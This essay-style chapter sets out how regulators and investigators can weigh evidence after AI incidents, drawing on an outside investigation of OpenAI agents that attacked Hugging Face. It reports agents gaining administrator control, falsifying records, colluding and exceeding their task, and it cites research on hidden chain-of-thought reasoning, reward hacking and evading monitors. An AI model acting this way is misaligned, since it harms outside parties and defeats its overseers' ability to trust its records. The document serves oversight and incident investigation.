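The copy of the message board had a different weakness, which was that agents could have altered its contents. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages earlier in the month but never saw one succeed. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they had no transcripts from the day when altering it would have been easiest.

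### Testing for missing records

Genuine transcripts can still mislead if someone has left out the important ones. The investigators had a good test for such omissions. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one.

On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified six. It then repeated the test on around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so the investigators had been trying to explain the attack without most of the evidence.

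OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them. They identified a likely author for six more and found none for the last one. If agents outside the set had written 5% of all messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. If the tracing was accurate, this supports the investigators' view that the set covered well over 95% of the board's activity, though the method cannot detect agents that never posted.

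Investigators found the falsified entries only on the third visit, after an AI search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had lasted only the planned two days, the report would have left them out.

### When AI reads the evidence

No human could have read all this in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. So Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading, including tracing the 100 messages. This work used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team then had to decide how much of that to check by hand.

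The analysis agents made some bad mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

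The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents. The other attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They were also concerned that reading about agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude.

A summary by a model that took part in the events is not an independent report on the transcripts. Having the same model read them again does not help much, since it may repeat the same error for the same reason.

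Hugging Face avoided this problem partly by accident. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. So it ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own computers, which it noted also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it, but GLM-5.2 turned out to have had no part in the attack. A regulator should have a model like this ready in advance, and preferably two from different developers. Human readers can then focus on the passages where the two models' analyses differ, plus a random sample of those where they agree, since both could be wrong.

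The regulator can also measure how often its AI reader misses false entries by planting some in copies of the transcripts. If it plants 50 and the reader finds 40, the reader misses about a fifth of entries like these. If the reader also finds 96 false entries that the regulator didn't plant, the transcripts probably contain about 120 of those. The estimate holds only if the unplanted entries are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

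### Chains of thought

The findings about motive depend on whether a model's chain of thought reveals the real reasons for what it does, and often it doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a scoring flaw it could exploit. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

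These models are old by now, and the percentages will differ for newer ones, but they help in interpreting what a chain of thought leaves out. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent acted on a certain piece of information, and that an agent that did so would mention it 25% of the time. If the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to 43%. If the agent would have mentioned it 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 5%.

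Chains of thought are more informative when the task requires the model to reason. A hint can change an answer without any visible reasoning, but a model planning a complicated cheat usually needs to write down some of the plan. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions.

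The July agents worked for days on complicated schemes and wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that they tried to falsify their reasoning. They may not have expected anyone to score the reasoning.

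This could change, because developers can accidentally teach a model to hide its reasons. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An investigator should ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its chains of thought. If it did, innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of innocence.

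### Confessions and introspection

Developers have also tried training models to admit misbehavior. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write a separate report after each answer, listing its instructions and whether it had followed them. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated in the answer. In tests designed to elicit misbehavior, the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

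That figure is easy to misread because it depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it hid the misbehaviour. The same figure would mean that the model left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but about 9% if it misbehaved in half of them. An investigator who already knows that something went wrong needs to know what share of misbehaviour the model leaves unconfessed. They also need to know how often it confesses to things it has not done, since training that rewards admissions could encourage false ones.

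A model can report its reasons honestly only if it has some access to them. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by planting a concept in a model's internal activity and asking whether it detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it almost never reported one when none had been planted. So these models can sometimes report on their own workings, but they usually fail.

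In another experiment, more worrying for investigators, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. It normally said the word was an accident. But if he also planted the matching concept in its earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. A sincere explanation can therefore be wrong because somebody has tampered with the model's internal activity.

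### False answers and lies

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants someone else to believe. There are at least three ordinary ways a model can give a false answer without lying.

An AI asked about its own actions may not have the information to answer. In July, one agent read messages it had sent but did not remember sending, because a reset had wiped that part of its history. If an investigator had asked whether it sent them, an honest answer would have been no. Similarly, if an investigator opens a new conversation with the model behind an agent, the new copy has no memory of what the agent did unless somebody supplies the records. Its denial is therefore closer to a guess about what such an agent would do.

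An AI may have the relevant information and describe it wrongly. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing, and there is no reason to think it was hiding anything.

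The AI may also understand the question differently from the person asking it. An agent that cut the power as part of a repair might say no when asked whether it did anything wrong.

In the electricity example, a false denial would therefore support the claim that the agent caused the failure, but would add little to the claim that it meant to. To show that the agent lied, the regulator would need evidence that it had the relevant information when it answered, such as a chain of thought from just before the denial that mentions cutting the supply. Finding out why the agent acted takes experiments as well as interviews.

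The agent's denial is very weak evidence of its innocence. After the engineer's accusation, the probability that the agent caused the failure was 2.9%. An innocent agent would nearly always deny causing it. If a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time, the denial lowers the probability to 2.7%.

A confession could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how often an innocent agent would confess. Suppose a guilty agent would confess 10% of the time. If an innocent agent would confess 5% of the time, a confession raises the probability of guilt from 2.9% to 5.7%. If an innocent agent would confess only 0.1% of the time, a confession raises it to 75%.

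The regulator can measure how often the agent would confess to a failure it did not cause, though it cannot measure how often a dismissed engineer makes things up. It can give 1,000 fresh copies of the same model the same kind of records and ask each copy about a different failure on a network where the agent never ran. If 50 copies confess, the false confession rate is about 5%. It is harder to learn how often a guilty agent would confess, because the regulator would have to stage failures that the agent really causes, and the agent may behave differently in a staged failure.

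### Two rules from the courts

Courts have long dealt with confessions to crimes that never happened. In 1660 William Harrison vanished from Chipping Campden in England. His servant, John Perry, said he had helped his mother and brother rob and murder Harrison. All three were hanged, and Harrison came home alive in 1662. Cases like this led to the *corpus delicti* rule in American law, under which prosecutors cannot convict someone on a confession without independent evidence that the crime happened.

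In its traditional form, the rule would not protect the agent much. It requires independent evidence that a crime occurred, but not that the person who confessed committed it. Everyone agrees that the power failed and that something wiped the log server, and a court might well count that as evidence of a crime. The US Supreme Court set a more useful standard for federal courts in *Opper v. United States* (1954), requiring substantial independent evidence that the confession was trustworthy. For an AI system, that evidence could be a detail in the confession that the questioners did not know and later confirmed from another source.

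Questioners can easily supply such details by mistake. *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined 40 people who had confessed to crimes and whom DNA evidence later cleared. All but two had supposedly given accurate details of the crime, which they must have learned from someone else, most likely the police. A model would be at least as easy to lead, because it can draw on everything in the prompt when it answers.

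English law took almost the opposite approach to computers. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament abolished the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was impractical and served no useful purpose. Courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Law Commission cited the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry.

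The Post Office's Horizon accounting software, made by Fujitsu, recorded shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, many of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. Defendants were free to challenge the records, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a supposed loss of about £74,000.

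In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff had been able to change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in which the prosecution had depended on Horizon's data and had no independent evidence of a real loss. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

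Some of those defendants had pleaded guilty. Jo Hamilton admitted false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. Her plea could not corroborate the computer's figures, because it resulted from them, but it would have seemed to confirm them to anyone reading the file.

Courts and regulators should neither presume that every AI record is accurate nor reject every record an agent could have altered. Presuming accuracy would repeat the Horizon mistake with a worse source, because an agent may alter its records to pass a test, which nobody has suggested Horizon did. Rejecting every alterable record would have forced the Hugging Face investigators to discard everything they learned about motive, even though they found nothing false in the great majority of transcripts.

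How far a regulator trusts a record should depend on who or what could change it. If the AI could not write to it, the regulator can start by assuming it is accurate, provided that whoever keeps it discloses known faults and everyone who had access. If the AI could write to it, the regulator should treat it much like a confession. It can suggest where to look, but a serious finding against anyone should also require independent evidence. Whoever controls the system should have to prove that its records are complete, because nobody else can.

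Institutions should ask for outside support whichever side the record helps. If the supplier in the electricity example produces a transcript in which the agent does nothing unusual, the regulator should ask for the same support as it would for one in which the agent cuts the power.

### What to do, and in what order

1. **Copy the records that the agent could not reach.** In the electricity example, these might include readings from neighbouring networks, logs kept by the telephone or internet provider, and backups stored elsewhere. They give the regulator something to compare everything else with, and some of them will soon expire. At the same time, another team should remove the agent's ability to change the remaining records and copy those too. Both teams should note who made each copy and when.

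2. **Compare the agent's records with the outside ones in both directions.** Investigators can take a random sample of actions from the transcripts and look for their effects elsewhere, which can expose invented entries. They should also take a sample of outside events, such as switches opening, and look for them in the transcripts, which can expose missing ones. If the outside records contain an instruction from the agent's account that its transcript lacks, that is much stronger evidence than anything the agent is likely to say. It still does not show who was using the account, and the engineer may have known the password.

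3. **Question the model last.** By then the investigators know enough to check its answers, and nothing it says can steer what they collect. They should start with open questions, hold back the details that only a participant would know, and keep every prompt. They also need to preserve the right model. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and put it out of reach of its own researchers as well. That was a reasonable way to contain it, but a regulator should make sure that somebody can still run a sealed copy under supervision.

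4. **Test the answers.** The regulator should put the same questions to many copies, with and without the real records, and include some failures that the agent cannot have caused. If copies with no records confess as often as copies that have them, the confession tells the regulator nothing about the blackout. If an answer leads to a backup that nobody knew about, the regulator can rely on what it finds there, whether or not it believes the rest of what the agent said.

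## When the evidence comes from the company

In the electricity example, the supplier could probably answer more of the regulator's questions than anyone else. It knows how it built the agent, it may have copies of the agent's commands, and its engineers can make sense of records that would take outsiders weeks to understand. So far it has only denied responsibility. That denial, like the agent's own, barely changes the probability that the agent caused the failure.

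The denial could also be honest and wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been out of that company's systems for a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. A regulator that receives a denial should ask what the supplier has checked. The regulator can test a claim that the supplier searched the agent's commands for that day and found none that opened a switch, whereas a reply that it has no evidence of involvement may mean that nobody has looked.

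Companies also have reasons to give incomplete or misleading accounts. An admission can be used in court, and the legal risk may be serious. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. He thought that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably have broken US computer-crime law. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave out technical details, because competitors can learn from them.

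This bias is hard to correct for because it can run in either direction. A company benefits from sounding safe to regulators and cautious customers, and from sounding powerful to investors. In its first announcement, as KQED quotes it, OpenAI blamed the attack on a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The admission that its own models were responsible was damaging, which makes it more believable. The remark about capability was much less damaging and may even have been good advertising. Both claims could be true, but the regulator should want more evidence for the one that helps the company.

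### Cruise and Anthropic

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, misled regulators mostly by omission. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and did not mention the dragging. The department later said that the video it saw had ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

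Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. Staff had planned to let the video show the dragging, but a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

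The California department found out because two agencies talked to each other. This check is easy, and the regulator in the electricity example could make it on the first day by asking the other three networks, the supplier's insurer and any other authority what the supplier has told them. It should also ask the supplier to confirm in writing that it has left out nothing important about the event, because a false signed statement is harder to excuse than a video that failed to play.

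Anthropic's report of November 2025 had the opposite slant, since it described a danger that outsiders had not known about. Anthropic said that a group it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic, the AI had done 80–90% of the work, and people had stepped in for only a handful of decisions. China denied involvement.

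Some security researchers complained that they could not check any of the claims in Anthropic's report, because it included no indicators of compromise. Reports of hacking campaigns usually list these, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own logs for them. Critics also pointed out that the story made Anthropic's product look powerful. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. No outsider could have caught the mistake from the published evidence.

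Parts of the report were against Anthropic's interests, though. It said that the attackers had fooled Claude into thinking it was doing legitimate security testing, and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and invented login details that did not work. A company trying only to advertise would probably have left that out. So the public had decent reason to believe that someone had misused Claude for hacking, less reason to accept the 80–90% figure, and almost no basis for judging who was behind it. If Anthropic could not safely publish its evidence, a government agency could have examined it and said publicly which claims the evidence supported.

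### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

Outside investigators are the obvious remedy, but they usually need the company to grant them access. OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July 2026, nine days after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues published the agreement in unusual detail, so readers can see how the terms affected the findings.

The investigators could answer seven questions:

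1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions closely match ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a reasonable question, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. But this answer is convenient for OpenAI, because a bad test is easier to replace than a badly trained model. It also doesn't explain why the models responded to an impossible task by attacking another company.

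METR's earlier proposal included questions that could help explain the incident, but the agreement left them out. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how to fix it, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also barred them from examining the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

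OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigators could not look into the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free computing credit. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on staff to supply the data they asked for.

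OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the general terms and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. These rights made the redactions much easier to interpret. For example, the private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

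Wijk and colleagues also said in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This pressure affected some of their judgements about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their candour counts in their favour, but readers cannot tell which sentences the pressure changed.

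### How more data changed the report

For the first visit, OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts and supplied about 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the full set arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

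On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for data that would let them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They also said they were willing to finish with the data they had, provided they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI chose this option because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer.

The second visit produced a much longer draft, with a warning that the roughly 285 transcripts it drew on probably covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI confirmed this with its own check and invited the investigators back to study a more complete set. The final report drew on about 1,300 transcripts.

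Choosing the first 285 by signs of the intrusion wasn't necessarily cherry-picking, and most engineers would probably start that way. But it favours agents that were caught carrying out the intrusion over those that planned, delegated or built tools. The larger set was chosen by a simpler rule, which the investigators could check against the message board.

With the larger set, they could see who had written and read most of the messages, and could reconstruct the large projects involving hundreds of agents. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated this coordination was, and had thought that "PHASEONE", a name that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of one of the projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had assigned work to many of the others. They also discovered the falsified records on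 that visit.

The report improved because the investigators were free to publish its weaknesses. If OpenAI had left them with only 285 transcripts, they would have reported that most of the evidence was missing. A regulator negotiating access for outside experts should make the right to publish a report's weaknesses one of its top demands.

### Strong precedent or inadequate inquiry

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise a strong precedent for independent investigations. OpenAI had given them over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on, and its researchers had been open and helpful.

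Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, according to Fortune (2026). He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read the records. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company might have limited the audit. As evidence that the agents' activity was wider than OpenAI had acknowledged, the letter cited nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had discovered later.

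Wildeford's comparison is a little too harsh if the wreckage stands for the main model, because OpenAI had sealed that model rather than destroyed it. But the investigators couldn't run it, so they couldn't test their explanations of what it had done. A plane crash investigator also doesn't normally need the airline's permission to ask about maintenance.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full investigation would need. Set beside the August investigation, it shows how far there is to go:

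| A full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | A little over 90% of the activity on the main board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
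| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see whether the behaviour disappears | Out of scope |

METR wants such an investigation to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Without those findings, a company can fix the vulnerability its agents exploited but leave them just as likely to look for another.

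Nothing in the August report was false, but an official who took it as a full account of the agents' misbehaviour would have been badly misinformed. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Soon after the report, journalists learned of the takeover of the German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose.

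Both sides have a good case, because OpenAI limited the questions much more than the answers. The report is good evidence about what the agents did that week and how they reasoned, and it includes findings unfavorable to OpenAI. It provides no evidence on the excluded topics, so the regulator should not be reassured by the lack of findings about them.

The report by Wijk and colleagues does not confirm OpenAI's own account either. OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* the same day (Fortune, 2026). In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the outside work informed its analysis, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report or check its claims before it came out. Where the two reports agree, they may be drawing on the same transcripts or even the same reasoning.

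A company can cite even a limited investigation when asked for evidence. When a congressman asked OpenAI for logs, the company cited the METR and Redwood assessment and its own publications. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office called this insufficient because OpenAI still had not released the logs.

### What a refusal shows

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people who can prove good news about themselves can be expected to reveal it. Suppose 100 AI companies have safety scores from 1 to 100, and each company knows its own score and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, outsiders will assume an average score of 50.5. Every company with a score of 51 or more then gains by publishing it. The remaining companies have an average of 25.5, so those with 26 or more publish too. This continues until only the company with a score of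 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, so outsiders should assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

The argument needs proof to be cheap and outsiders to know that the company has it. With AI incidents, there are several reasons why an innocent company might still refuse:

- **Trade secrets.** Logs can reveal how a company trains its models. This is often a good reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason not to show them to an inspector who is bound to secrecy.
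- **Privacy.** Transcripts may contain customers' messages or passwords. The company can usually remove these, although it takes time and someone else has to check that it removed nothing more.
- **Security.** A full account of an attack can teach others to repeat it. But some details help defenders much more than attackers, which is why researchers wanted Anthropic's indicators of compromise.
- **The evidence never existed.** A company can't produce a log that it never kept, and it may not be able to prove that it never kept one.

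The last possibility undermines the argument even when proof costs nothing, as the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that half the companies never kept the evidence and outsiders can't tell which. A company with a low score can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. On the same scale, companies that have the evidence stay silent if they score below about 41, and outsiders correctly estimate that silent companies average about 41. If only a tenth of companies lack the evidence, the cut-off falls to about 24. A rule that forces companies to keep logs therefore makes silence stronger evidence of a low score, even before anyone inspects the logs.

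People may also be too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in laboratory experiments published in 2021. Participants with bad news often withheld it, and the people they withheld it from were not suspicious enough of their silence. A company may therefore lose less by saying nothing to the public than the theory predicts.

In the OpenAI investigation, evidence was missing for more than one reason. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues estimated that resets of the agents' working environments had wiped 3–4% of the logs, but they didn't know how many other transcripts had stopped early. The resets can be explained without assuming bad intent, but OpenAI should be able to say why the other transcripts stopped early.

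In the electricity example, suppose the regulator asks the supplier for its logs and the supplier refuses. After the engineer's accusation, the probability that the agent caused the failure was 2.9%. If 95% of guilty suppliers would refuse, and half of innocent ones would too because they fear leaks or kept no logs, the refusal raises that probability to only 5.4%.

The regulator can make the refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. It can offer to read the logs on the supplier's premises, promise confidentiality, let a neutral expert remove customers' data, and accept a sworn statement about which logs never existed. If only 2% of innocent suppliers would still refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 59%. These percentages are guesses, but the regulator should make these offers before it treats a refusal as strong evidence.

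### When evidence has been destroyed

Courts have a similar rule, called adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting.

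US federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under a rule revised in 2015, a civil court can tell a jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss was merely careless, the court can order milder remedies, provided the loss harmed the other side. The party must also have had a duty to keep the records because it was already in a lawsuit or should have expected one.

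A regulator estimating a probability does not have to follow this rule, but the distinction between careless loss and deliberate destruction is useful. Innocent companies lose records through carelessness nearly as often as guilty ones, so such a loss is weak evidence of guilt. Innocent companies are much less likely than guilty ones to destroy records after being told to keep them. The regulator should therefore send the supplier a written order on the first day to preserve its logs. If the logs disappear the day after the order arrives, that is strong evidence of guilt, whereas their earlier removal by a routine 30-day deletion would be very weak evidence.

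The wiped server in the example belonged to the network. The regulator shouldn't hold the loss of its logs against the supplier unless there is evidence that the supplier's staff or its agent wiped them. It would be circular to assume that the agent wiped the logs and then that the missing logs would have proved the agent's guilt.

### What developers have to report

Some laws now require developers to report incidents without waiting for someone to ask. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out the main duties in California and the EU, along with New York's shorter deadline:

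| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, enforceable since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

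The EU rules require the most. Companies that sign the code must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the root cause and the chain of events, and companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the underlying law in some other way.

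California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to report. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Incident reports go to the state, not to the public.

The legal definitions of a reportable incident leave a lot out. KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the duty covers death, injury and catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test. That summary omits the law's clause on models that deceive their developer, which might cover the attack, since it exempts only tests designed to provoke deception and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. But the clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which a company's lawyers could dispute for a long time. New York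 has adopted the same definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note, so its shorter deadline won't solve this problem.

California's deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that has not yet connected its model to a disaster has nothing to report, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring a short notice whenever a company has good reason to suspect its model was involved, and letting it withdraw the notice later without penalty.

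The supplier in the electricity example might not have to report under any of these rules. The rules apply mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models, and the supplier may have built its agent on another company's model. That company might have to report, but it may not know that the power failed. The regulator should therefore find out who developed the model and contact that company separately.

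### Outside auditors

Regular audits could help because an auditor who already knows a company's systems can start work much sooner after a disaster. The EU code partly provides for this by committing companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model is considered "similarly safe or safer". According to Kodama and Chen, the company should give these evaluators adequate access, documentation and computing power, and the code recommends at least 20 business days with the model before its release.

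Starting on 1 January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits will check compliance with the law, which is a narrower task than finding out why a model misbehaved.

One thing to look for in an auditor's contract is whether the company can block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but a veto makes favourable reviews harder to trust even when the company never uses it. Suppose a company receives five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and blocks four of the critical ones. The public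 then sees five favourable reviews and one critical one, even though each of the six may be honest.

Two weeks later, METR published another review under better terms, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to the review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also had much more access to internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have some reason to believe an auditor's agreement with a company if the auditor also publishes disagreements like this one.

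AVERI, an organisation founded to develop AI auditing, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information. Companies often resist giving auditors such access because of trade secrets, and auditors may not want companies to see their tests in advance. Technology can help. MINT Lab describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

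The harder problem is who chooses the auditor. If the company does, an auditor that writes a damaging report may lose the next contract. METR and Redwood had a similar fear of losing future invitations. A regulator could instead appoint auditors from an approved list, charge the company a fixed fee and guarantee access for several years. After a serious incident, the regulator should also be able to send in a different auditor from the one that approved the system, because the original auditor might have to admit it missed something.

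## When the evidence comes from an insider

In the electricity example, the supplier and the agent both deny that the agent cut the power, and only the engineer contradicts them. Even an insider whose story turns out to be wrong can tell investigators which records exist and what the company calls them. This can save weeks of requesting the wrong records.

An insider's knowledge has limits, though, and listeners often miss them. The engineer, for instance, may not have seen the failure they describe.

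### Events, hearsay and forecasts

An insider may describe events they saw, pass on hearsay, and forecast danger, usually all in the same account. The three may not be equally reliable, but it is easy to believe them equally because they come from the same person.

Alex Turner, a researcher, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after it signed a Pentagon contract he opposed. On 5 October, he made all three kinds of claim to the New York City Council. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Turner said he sent Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Turner could prove that by producing the message. He also said that Hassabis passed the pages to two policy executives, who did not finish evaluating them before Google signed. Turner may know this only from colleagues, so the council would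 need to ask the executives. Finally, he put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", which no message could confirm.

Inside access helps most with claims about past events, because few other people were there. It helps somewhat with forecasts about the next year or two, since insiders see unreleased models and know how carefully staff test them. It helps much less with a forecast of human extinction, which also depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on what governments do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than well-informed people from other fields.

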